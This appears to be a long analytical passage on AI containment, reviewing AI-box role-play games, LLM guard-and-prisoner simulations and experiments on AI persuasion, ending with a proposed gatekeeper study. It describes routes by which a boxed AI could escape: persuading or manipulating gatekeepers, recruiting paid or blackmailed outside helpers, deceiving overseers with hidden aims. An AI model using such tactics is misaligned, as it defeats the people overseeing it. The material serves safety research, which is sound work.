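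In a passage from the 1960s that Vinge quotes, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. If people had to learn this from the machine, they would depend on its advice even for how to box it.

The third route is help from an outsider, who has no authority over the AI and may not know that there is a box. Yudkowsky mentions a night janitor with a cellphone, and his rules exclude this case too. Bostrom thinks one pliable accomplice would probably be enough for a superintelligence to complete its secret preparations. He retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI with internet access designs molecules, orders the DNA for them by email and finds somebody it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the contents of the vials. The design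 work is far beyond human ability, but Bostrom observes that people all over the world display the skills needed to find such a helper every day.

An AI looking for a helper doesn't have to persuade any particular person. If one person in a thousand would agree, and their decisions are independent, an AI that approached a thousand people would find at least one helper with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. But each person it approaches could report it, so a large search is hard to keep secret. A more basic obstacle is that the AI needs a way to contact people. The sealed machine in Yudkowsky's dialogue can reach an outsider only through its programmers or through careless security. An agent that sends emails or posts in public as part of its job can already reach outsiders.

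So the third premise depends on superintelligence more for some ways of exploiting people than for others. Persuading a determined and well-prepared gatekeeper to open the box may well require it, and Yudkowsky's own dialogue allows that a box might hold an AI of less than human intelligence. Advice can do damage as soon as an agent produces work faster than people can check it. To do damage deliberately, the agent must also foresee a consequence that its readers miss, as a specialist often can when advising a layperson. An agent can get useful help from an outsider even if it is no more persuasive than an ordinary swindler. Weaker agents are less likely to succeed in any single attempt, but people run them in large numbers and give them more ways to communicate than the early writers would have allowed.

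### Turning it off, and wanting it on

*Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes a review by Brian Clegg, who thought the book gave too little attention to simply pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. For a machine in a single building, this is a real safeguard if somebody notices the danger in time and is willing to act. But people may not recognize bad advice from the AI until they have followed it, and cutting the power then doesn't undo what they have done. The AI's messages can also influence what people believe about it, and therefore whether they are willing to shut it down.

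The same post quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who expected people to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. He saw this as an ordinary engineering problem, with the whole world watching for mistakes. This kind of correction has worked for many technologies, and it is reasonable to rely on it for errors that people can recognize and survive. It protects less against a mistake that looks like a good decision at the time.

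Switching off an AI also means giving up the benefits people built it to provide. Wanting those benefits puts them under pressure to open the box even before the AI has said anything. Chalmers expected many of the benefits of a smarter-than-human AI to come from giving it access to the internet and physical machinery. Sponsors may not tolerate confinement making the AI less useful, according to IEET's summary, and developers could grow impatient with tripwires that keep interrupting their work.

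Competition adds to the pressure. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less capable than unrestricted machines, and that human rivalry would favour the more dangerous versions. He was writing about built-in rules, but the argument applies equally to a box. *Superintelligence 13* warns that a team with a well-confined AI could fall behind a less careful one. In the discussion below the post, a political scientist objected to commenters writing about what "we" should do, as if a single group controlled the box. Rival states are involved, as are agencies within one country that compete for money and keep secrets from one another.

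These pressures don't depend on the AI being superintelligent, or even misaligned. Anthropic, for example, moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine for practical reasons.

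## What did the AI-box role-play games show?

Yudkowsky offered to settle the argument with a role-play game, which led to two games in 2002, and other people have since played many more. One person plays a boxed AI, another plays its gatekeeper, and they type messages to each other for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to release the AI. The gatekeeper only has to keep refusing until time is up to win, yet several gatekeepers have lost.

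### The rules

For the first two games, the players agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the other rules after the second game, though he says he had already followed the ones that restrict the AI player.

Those restrictions exclude ways of winning that don't involve changing the gatekeeper's mind. The AI can promise or threaten anything within the story, but the person playing it can't offer the gatekeeper $100 or hire thugs. The gatekeeper also has to release the AI knowingly. Tricking them into typing "You are out" in reply to some other question doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept a dangerous design. That last rule mattered in *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, where the AI player recalls designing nanobots that passed a check by the gatekeeper's engineers and ended up in the atmosphere, which in real life would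 have been much like an escape.

The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time and can't turn away to listen to music. They also can't cut the conversation short by threatening to destroy the machine or by making demands that nobody could act out. If they demand a cure for cancer before releasing the AI, the AI player can claim to provide one, and both then treat it as real. If they ask for a week to think, the AI player can say that a week has passed. The AI player also decides the results of any tests on the AI. The gatekeeper can resist by any means, including bad logic and dropping out of character, and settles disputes about the rules.

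Yudkowsky wanted to test people who said they could listen to anything an AI told them and still refuse to let it out, and the rules suit that purpose. They would be poor rules for running a real box, where an overseer could take a week to decide, consult colleagues and test whether a cure the AI offered works.

The AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum for refusing to let the AI out, which gives the gatekeeper some reason to hold out. Neither player may reveal anything about the conversation except its outcome unless both agree. This secrecy lets them behave in ways that would embarrass them in public. It also prevents sceptics from reading the log and concluding that they would have held out, when the AI player might have tried something different on them.

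### Who let the AI out?

Both gatekeepers in 2002 had told Yudkowsky that they couldn't imagine any words that would change their minds, but both released the AI. He required later gatekeepers to hold the same view and to seriously favour boxing a superhuman AI.

He relaxed the condition for three later games, which he describes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing the AI. They seemed curious rather than convinced that nobody could persuade them, but the money tempted him, so he played after checking that they could afford to lose it. The first of the three released the AI and the next two refused. He then stopped, because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

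The gatekeeper who released the AI in the third game later said they had planned to ignore the money because they were interested in Yudkowsky's methods. They doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason outside the game to refuse, and still supported boxing where it makes sense.

The most detailed reports of later games come from Tuxedage, a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) describes one game Tuxedage won as gatekeeper and one as the AI. Yudkowsky's rules allow a gatekeeper to type "k" after every message or browse the web during the game. Tuxedage banned both, so the gatekeeper had to read and answer each message.

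The losing gatekeeper, SoundLogic, had won every previous game in that role. Before playing, Tuxedage researched SoundLogic's moral views and opinions about AI, then wrote a script of 30 to 40 possible lines of attack, including logical arguments, pleading and emotional blackmail. Tuxedage planned to move through them too fast for SoundLogic to think carefully about any of them. The gatekeeper from one of Tuxedage's earlier games read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. SoundLogic commented under the post that, after a fair bit of thought, they no longer stood by the decision to release the AI, which makes this release look more like manipulation than persuasion.

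Tuxedage then accepted the two highest bidders as gatekeepers and lost to both. In the first of these games, which Tuxedage described in a later post, the players agreed that the gatekeeper, Alexei, would decide the facts of the imaginary world. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died each day it stayed in the box, Alexei could reply that in this world nobody dies. The second gatekeeper had studied Tuxedage's earlier posts and used deception to disrupt the script. Both gatekeepers said they had come close to giving in.

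Datawitch (2024), a more recent gatekeeper, lost to a housemate, and recalls in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* having been certain of beating anyone of roughly equal ability. The game lasted about four hours, with the players in separate rooms. They bet no money and hadn't announced the game publicly beforehand, and the AI player knew Datawitch well.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Money | Gatekeeper's decision |
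|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 to the gatekeeper for refusing | Released |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 to the gatekeeper for refusing | Released |
| Yudkowsky, three later games | People who offered large stakes | Thousands of dollars from the gatekeeper for releasing | One released, two refused |
| Tuxedage, January 2013 | Leotal | Not stated | Refused |
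| Tuxedage, 2013 | SoundLogic | $20 from the gatekeeper to play, $40 more for releasing | Released |
| Tuxedage, September 2013 | Alexei | $300 from the gatekeeper to play, $750 in all for releasing | Refused |
| Tuxedage, September 2013 | Anonymous | Same as for Alexei | Refused |
| Tuxedage, later | Anonymous | Not stated | Released |
| Ra, 2024 | Datawitch | None | Released |

The largest series is one of the least well documented. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* page, Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. Many but not all of them let the AI out. A commenter under Tuxedage's post, describing what seems to be the same series, remembered that everyone gave in except a woman who considered AI research immoral, but called this memory extremely fallible.

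Reports of gatekeepers winning are easy to find but usually short. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, a losing AI player says they had plenty of volunteers to play gatekeeper. Two commenters on Datawitch's post had won as gatekeepers, one of them "with ease". Another two offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make them release the AI. An AI player with a one in eleven chance of winning would break even on that bet.

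### How often does the AI get out?

Yudkowsky's gatekeepers released the AI in three games out of five, or 60%, but five games are far too few to establish a rate. Suppose every gatekeeper has the same probability $p$ of releasing the AI. The usual 95% interval then leaves out values of $p$ that would make a result at least this high, or at least this low, happen less than 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the value at which three or more releases in five games would have a probability of 2.5%:

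$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5 = 0.025$, which gives $p \approx 0.15$.

Its upper end is the value at which three or fewer releases would have that probability:

$1 - 5p^4(1-p) - p^5 = 0.025$, which gives $p \approx 0.95$.

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the five gatekeepers were a random sample, which they weren't. Tuxedage won two of five games as the AI, and the same calculation gives a range of about 5% to 85%.

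Larger stakes may well make gatekeepers much less likely to release the AI, but Yudkowsky's five games can't confirm it. Both low-stakes games ended in release, and only one of the three high-stakes games did. But if three releases fell at random among five games, both low-stakes games would be among them 30% of the time. The first two gatekeepers were also convinced that they couldn't lose, while the later three were mostly curious.

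Selective reporting could distort the wider record far more. Suppose the AI player wins 5 of every 100 games, and players write about every AI win but only one in ten AI losses. Readers would find 5 releases and 9 or 10 refusals, so the AI would seem to escape about a third of the time. A gatekeeper who commented on Datawitch's post raised this possibility, having won a game and not reported it because the result had seemed predictable. The problem affects Yudkowsky's own series less because he reported his losses.

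No systematic data support the claim, which circulates online, that the AI escapes in 60 to 70% of games, and other versions contradict it. *AI in a Box Experiment* reports that about 60% of gatekeepers held out, the reverse of the online figure, and *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* says Yudkowsky escaped half the time. In 2013, Tuxedage believed that AI wins were rare among the many games played. Corwin's series seems to suggest the opposite, so an overall rate would depend mostly on which games were counted.

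### What a release is worth as evidence

Yudkowsky wanted to test the claim that a text chat could not change the mind of anyone who had firmly decided not to release the AI. A single genuine release is enough to refute it. Several people were sure they would refuse but then released the AI. SoundLogic had put the chance of losing at 1%, then raised it to 10% after hearing about Tuxedage's earlier games. Alexei won, but still concluded that whether you can think of a persuasive argument is a terrible guide to whether one exists.

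AI players can be overconfident too. Tuxedage predicted a 90% chance of beating Alexei and an 85% chance of beating the anonymous gatekeeper, but lost both games. If those forecasts had been accurate and the games independent, the chance of losing both would have been $0.10 \times 0.15 = 1.5\%$. The first forecast came before the rule change, though Tuxedage expected the change to make little difference. SoundLogic and the two gatekeepers who won thought afterwards that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80 to 90% of the time. Tuxedage had then won one game in four as the AI, though against people who had paid to play and badly wanted to win. Tuxedage wondered whether the gatekeepers were impressed partly because they had spent so much money, which is a reason to be careful with any player's impressions.

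The secrecy rule makes the releases harder to trust. A gatekeeper might have agreed to lose so that people would take the danger of AI more seriously, or accepted a bribe. Yudkowsky denies having bribed anyone or broken the spirit of the game, and says he had no special trick and won "the hard way". I see no particular reason to doubt him, but the published record can't rule out collusion or bribery.

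As a remedy, a commenter on Datawitch's post suggested that a trusted third party read the log and report only whether the gatekeeper had taken a bribe or given in so as to promote AI safety. Tuxedage's games had a limited version of this check, in which the readers were other players. Hal Finney, a reader of Yudkowsky's rules, proposed that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's commitment was.

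Publishing whole logs would teach outsiders more, but it could change the game. One of the players in Datawitch's game said the conversation would probably have been different without the expectation of privacy. Yudkowsky was also right about how readers would react. The top-rated comment on pinkgothic's (2015) account of winning as the AI, *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, came from a reader who said they would never have done what the gatekeeper did if they were worried that the AI was unfriendly. But the account let that reader judge whether the gatekeeper's reasons would apply to somebody guarding a real system. For most of the other games in which the gatekeeper released the AI, nobody outside the game knows the gatekeeper's reasons.

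I think the critics' best objection is that gatekeepers know they aren't releasing anything. If they give in, they lose a few dollars or some pride, and may get an interesting story. A real overseer would risk their job and, if they took the early writers seriously, possibly everyone's lives. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* doubts that Yudkowsky could talk a prison guard into freeing him within a few hours, since guards rarely release prisoners voluntarily, even prisoners cleverer than they are.

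Prisons rely on more than one guard's willpower. In the forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, Byzantine Laser points out that a guard who wants to help a prisoner still has to get past a colleague at the front door who has much less interest in that prisoner. Yudkowsky's rules remove that colleague, so the comparison with prisons is a good argument for putting several people in charge of a real box, but it doesn't show that one person alone would hold out.

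Defenders of the game reply that a human player is a weak substitute for a superintelligence. Datawitch adds that a gatekeeper in the game only has to last two hours, whereas a real one might work full time, and that a real AI might escape without anyone's consent. Datawitch considers a win by a human playing the AI under these handicaps at least weak evidence that a much stronger mind could get out. This is a reasonable answer to critics who point to the games that gatekeepers won.

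An AI more capable than the human player would be more persuasive, but a gatekeeper guarding a real AI would also have far more reason to refuse, and the games don't measure how these differences balance out. If a gatekeeper released the AI mainly because the story was absorbing and nothing depended on it, a superintelligence facing a frightened professional would need another way to succeed. It might have one, but the game wouldn't have revealed it. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and I think he's right.

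### Language models as guard and prisoner

Researchers can repeat a game thousands of times and publish every word if language models play both roles. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) did this in *I Want to Break Free!*, with a scenario inspired by the Stanford prison experiment, a controversial 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners. One model played a guard whose goal was to keep order, and another played a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine.

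The researchers tested five models whose weights are public. They varied the prisoner's goal, the two personalities, and whether the instructions mentioned that the conversation was research or might become abusive. This gave 200 scenarios, and they ran each one ten times, for 2,000 conversations. Human readers judged whether the prisoner had succeeded. Two of the models, Mixtral and Mistral2, failed to keep to their roles in 73% and 91% of their conversations, so the researchers dropped them. The other three produced 993 usable conversations.

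| Model | Prisoner got extra yard time | Prisoner escaped | Prisoner with the escape goal never tried to persuade the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 65% | 3% | 91% |
| Command-r | 51% | 5% | 68% |
| Orca2 | 23% | 6.5% | 48% |

Escape rates were low partly because the prisoners seldom tried to escape. When a prisoner did try, the guard gave in about 37% of the time with Llama3, 16% with Command-r and 12% with Orca2. The Llama3 figure comes from fewer than 20 attempts, so it is nearly as uncertain as Yudkowsky's 60%.

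When prisoners did try, the odds of success were about nine times higher for yard time than for escape. The odds were also three times higher with a respectful guard and a peaceful prisoner than when the instructions gave neither a personality, while an abusive guard reduced them by more than three quarters. Most successes came within the prisoner's first three messages. The human gatekeepers who lost to Tuxedage and Datawitch's housemate gave in only after long pressure, so the model guards probably gave in for different reasons.

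Campedelli and colleagues didn't set out to reproduce human behaviour, and there are good reasons not to treat their results as evidence of how people would act. A model guard has no job to lose, doesn't fear what the prisoner will do outside, and doesn't get tired over a long shift or grow fond of a prisoner over several weeks. Its firmness depends on its training and on a few words in its instructions, which the researchers could change from "respectful" to "abusive" between runs. Models trained to be helpful may also agree to a polite request more readily than a human guard would.

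The simulation is more relevant to systems in which one model acts as gatekeeper for another, such as when a second model approves an agent's commands. Its finding that a guard's instructions strongly affect whether it gives in is a practical warning for such systems. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 or earlier. More recent studies have tested AI persuasion on real people, and Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that the AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans.

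## How persuasive are current models when tested on people?

The finding Clark reported comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supported the work. In four experiments, human and AI persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, filing their plans before collecting data.

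### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy on scales from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic, and the effects below are differences from that group.

Some of the human persuaders had won a four-round online persuasion tournament, and others had competed at world debating championships. The experts could choose their issues, research them beforehand and win bonuses of £1,000. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by giving information.

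Across the first two experiments, the AI moved people's ratings by an average of 13.9 points. In the first, the debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than the AI's. Before the second, the debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments, but their effect was still 4.1 points smaller. A version of the AI limited to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages only tied with the coached debaters.

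| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before a message | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points smaller |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points smaller |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points smaller |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The restriction changed both speed and length, so it's unclear from the tie which matters more. Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, roughly one every 23 seconds, while the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, and the researchers don't know whether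 people weigh each claim, wait for one that suits them, or take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A developer reading an agent's long explanation of a bug fix has the advantage of knowing the subject, but probably can't check a claim every 23 seconds either.

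The third experiment compared the AI with 19 canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than the AI did.

The fourth experiment measured donations to charity. Behaviour was worth testing separately because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reported that effects on attitudes didn't reliably predict effects on behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the average donation was about 7p higher after a conversation with a canvasser and about 21p higher after one with Claude Opus 4.6.

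The first version of the paper described this as a nearly threefold advantage, and the November revision puts it at more than threefold. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The gap of 11p to 18p between the AI and the canvassers is more reliable. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary donations, let alone large ones.

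Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When the researchers recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. This fading is a serious weakness for a political campaign, but it is less reassuring about a gatekeeper, who has to stay persuaded only until the access is granted. In Tuxedage's game, SoundLogic regretted releasing the AI only after the game had ended.

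### Steering people towards wrong answers

Researchers can't mark policy opinions as right or wrong, but a gatekeeper's decision often depends on a fact, such as whether a change to the checkout page exposes customers' orders. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on questions of fact, using a quiz in which people earned money for correct answers.

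Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the advice might not help.

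People chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a paid human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for the correct answer, the figures were close, at 88.6% and 85.1%. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Some of them would have answered wrongly anyway, so the ten-point difference between Claude and the humans is a clearer result than the 45.7% alone.

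Claude's influence also declined during the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. This suggests that people can learn to distrust a chatbot that is often wrong, but the quiz forced the AI to mislead them about half the time. The AI Bostrom worried about would behave well until it had something to gain. A developer whose agent has fixed 99 bugs correctly, for example, has no similar reason to distrust its explanation of the hundredth.

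The two studies disagree about why AI persuades so well. Liu and colleagues suggest that their models expressed more conviction than people did. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this and found that their AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and that adjusting for such wording didn't reduce its advantage. The studies used different models and tasks, so both explanations could be right.

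Sabour and colleagues studied manipulation more directly in a 2025 trial with 233 participants. People discussed a financial or emotional decision with one of three assistants. One tried to help, another had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim and a set of psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, about 60% of people with either manipulative assistant shifted towards the harmful option, compared with 36% of those with the helpful one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% and 13%. The tactics made no noticeable difference, so a model with a hidden aim could apparently manipulate people without being taught how.

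Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, promoted the theories just as readily and had about the same effect.

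People who heard the AI argue for the conspiracy rated its arguments as better and its manner as more collaborative than did people who heard it argue against the conspiracy. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more.

After the first experiment, another conversation correcting the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. However, this depended on the researchers knowing who had been deceived and about what. If a model deceived a gatekeeper, nobody could correct the gatekeeper's beliefs this way until someone discovered the deception.

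Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, and the share of plainly false claims from 23% to 6%. Belief still rose, which suggests that a model can make a dubious theory more convincing using mostly true statements. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies, so this result is little evidence of how persuasive it would have been if it had agreed.

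### Why hasn't this changed elections?

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AISI, 2026) draws on two years of studies with more than 80,000 participants. AISI agrees that AI can outperform human experts in short text conversations. It also lists reports of AI helping people get jobs under false identities, recruit extremists and run propaganda in many languages, and of an agent that pressured a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. But AISI notes that these examples don't show how effective the influence was.

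The best evidence on that point comes from a field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

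Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have a political argument. The result doesn't show that the model argued badly, since it had few chances to argue if people seldom mentioned economic policy. An agent asking for access to a database doesn't have this limitation, because its request is the subject of the conversation.

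Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that laboratory results have not carried over to the real world at all. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. If the ads had worked, Republicans might have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races Democrats did better than predicted, by about four points.

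This is weak evidence about how persuasive models are in conversation, because an ad can't answer a voter's objections. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads, and polls get results wrong for many reasons. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try.

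Text-message chatbots offer a closer comparison. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign replied, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand people targeted. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using the technology mainly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

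Foreign influence operations have also had little visible success. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, published in 2024, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Models were much weaker then, but DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) still finds it uncertain whether these campaigns affect public opinion, even though AI can make them larger and better.

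Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants agree to read long messages and may not hold their opinions strongly. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader* that winning somebody's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

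Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought, defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships and changing what whole groups believe. Linch's informed guess is that current AI falls somewhere between an average person and an average professional on that definition. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. Linch also points out that published studies lag behind the newest models and that ethical rules prevent researchers from testing the most unscrupulous methods.

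Researchers in Zurich ignored those rules when they secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the AI accounts appeared more successful than 98% of users, partly because they lied, such as by posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. This is some evidence of strong AI persuasion outside the laboratory, but only among people who had already agreed to listen.

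### Taking an AI's side

Some people who spend a lot of time with an AI have ended up defending it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing whether the company's language model LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory text. Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, tried to find it a lawyer and published an edited transcript in which the model's replies described a fear of being turned off. Google rejected the claim, put Lemoine on leave and later dismissed him for breaching its confidentiality rules.

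The transcript is poor evidence that LaMDA was trying to recruit anyone. Lemoine's questions invited it to discuss its sentience, and a model trained on human writing can easily continue a conversation like that. But the case shows that someone whose job was to look for faults in a model could become its advocate. Lemoine couldn't have released LaMDA on his own, though, and colleagues who examined his claims weren't convinced.

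The 2025 campaign for GPT-4o had more effect. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some of whom felt they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. The users helped to reverse the withdrawal even though they had no control over OpenAI's systems. This is close to what the early writers feared about people wanting an AI switched on, except that no AI had to plan it. The users liked GPT-4o, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep them happy.

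*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) separates relationship-seeking from persuasion and deception. In the long-term studies it describes, people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less, and they became most attached to an AI that was only moderately relationship-seeking.

Users can become attached to a model because a company trained it to be pleasant. Influence is deliberate only if the model selects its messages for their effect on what the user will decide. A warm transcript is consistent with either. A better test would compare the model's messages when a decision about its access or replacement is approaching with its messages to the same people at other times. If it became warmer or needier only when it had something to gain, that would be evidence of deliberate influence. Either way, a gatekeeper's fondness for an agent could be a problem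 for the security of a box.

### What carries over to a gatekeeper?

The main reason to doubt that AI persuasion works outside experiments is that people don't pay attention to it, as when a voter ignores a text message. This gives little reassurance about gatekeepers, who are more like the experiments' participants because reading the agent's messages is part of their job. The developer who asked for the bug fix, for example, wants to know what the agent did.

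A gatekeeper would usually know that the messages come from an AI and might have been warned about manipulation, but neither is clearly a protection. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that people believed. Among those who knew in advance that it would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points. The warning reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 2.5. The AI was also arguing for the truth, and the experiment didn't test whether people who expect lies would read more critically.

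Knowing that the other party is an AI may even make people less careful. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in arguing with something they couldn't persuade, and changed their minds more. Unlike these participants, a gatekeeper has a reason to object even if the agent can't be persuaded, because the gatekeeper's aim is to test the agent's case.

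In an AISI study of more than 42,000 people, which Simon summarizes, adapting political arguments to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference, while adding facts made a large one. This is somewhat reassuring, because an agent that works with somebody every day could learn a lot about them. Tuxedage researched the moral views of the gatekeeper SoundLogic before beating them, and such an agent could learn far more than that. But the study's result may not extend to other kinds of personal information, such as knowing that a particular administrator is tired on Friday afternoons.

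The effect of training gatekeepers is harder to assess because Hackenburg and colleagues coached only the persuaders. The people being persuaded had no special expertise in the policies they discussed, whereas a gatekeeper may know the system better than the agent does. Expertise should help most with claims that the gatekeeper can check quickly.

The largest difference is that a boxed AI would have to get a professional to break a rule and risk their job, which is much harder than moving a rating by 14 points or obtaining 21p of somebody's bonus. An average effect doesn't show how often people would take such a step. Suppose that gatekeepers' willingness to grant a forbidden request follows a bell curve on a scale from 0 to 100, with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 15, and that they grant it only if their willingness exceeds 70. About 0.4% would grant it. If the AI's messages raised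 everyone's willingness by 14 points, about 4% would.

These numbers are invented to show how a gatekeeper's confidence and the experimental results could both be justified. Ninety-six gatekeepers in a hundred would still refuse, but a company with a thousand of them would go from about 4 bad approvals to about 40. The calculation also assumes that persuasion shifts determined people as far as undecided ones. Costello and colleagues deliberately chose theories that people were unsure about, so their results can't support that assumption.

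Many access decisions are much less dramatic than releasing an AI. A request to add one address to an allowlist may seem minor and reasonable, and the person who approves it may never learn that it was a mistake. The persuasion experiments are more informative about decisions like this than about releasing an AI. The quiz is probably the closest match, since people had to choose using advice they couldn't fully check, with money at stake.

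### Testing an access decision

None of these trials asked people to give an AI more access. A controlled study could ask this of people who already approve such requests at work, such as system administrators. The researchers would train them on a written policy and have each supervise an agent on a realistic job for several days. To recreate the conflict between getting the job done and keeping the agent restricted, participants would earn a bonus for finished work and lose a much larger one for approving a request that broke the policy.

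At some point, the agent would need to ask for more access. The researchers would randomly divide the participants into four groups. One would receive the request on a plain form with no room for argument, and another would receive messages from a skilled human persuader. The other two would receive messages from an AI, which would be allowed to lie to only one of them. Comparing the two AI groups would show how much deception added to the effect of honest argument, and comparing them with the human persuader's group would show whether the AI was more persuasive than a skilled person.

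Half of the requests in each group should be ones the policy allows. Otherwise a participant could get a perfect score by refusing everything, and a gatekeeper who does that would be useless in an ordinary job. The participants would have to believe that the access was real. The software would not connect the agent to anything, and the researchers would explain this afterwards.

The study would need to be fairly large because bad approvals should be rare. If 2% of people approved a forbidden request on the plain form and 6% did after reading the AI's messages, the study would need about 375 people facing a forbidden request in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Keeping some participants with the same agent for several months would cost more, but it would test whether gatekeepers who have grown attached to an agent approve more of its requests.

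## What happened when agents exceeded their limits in 2026?

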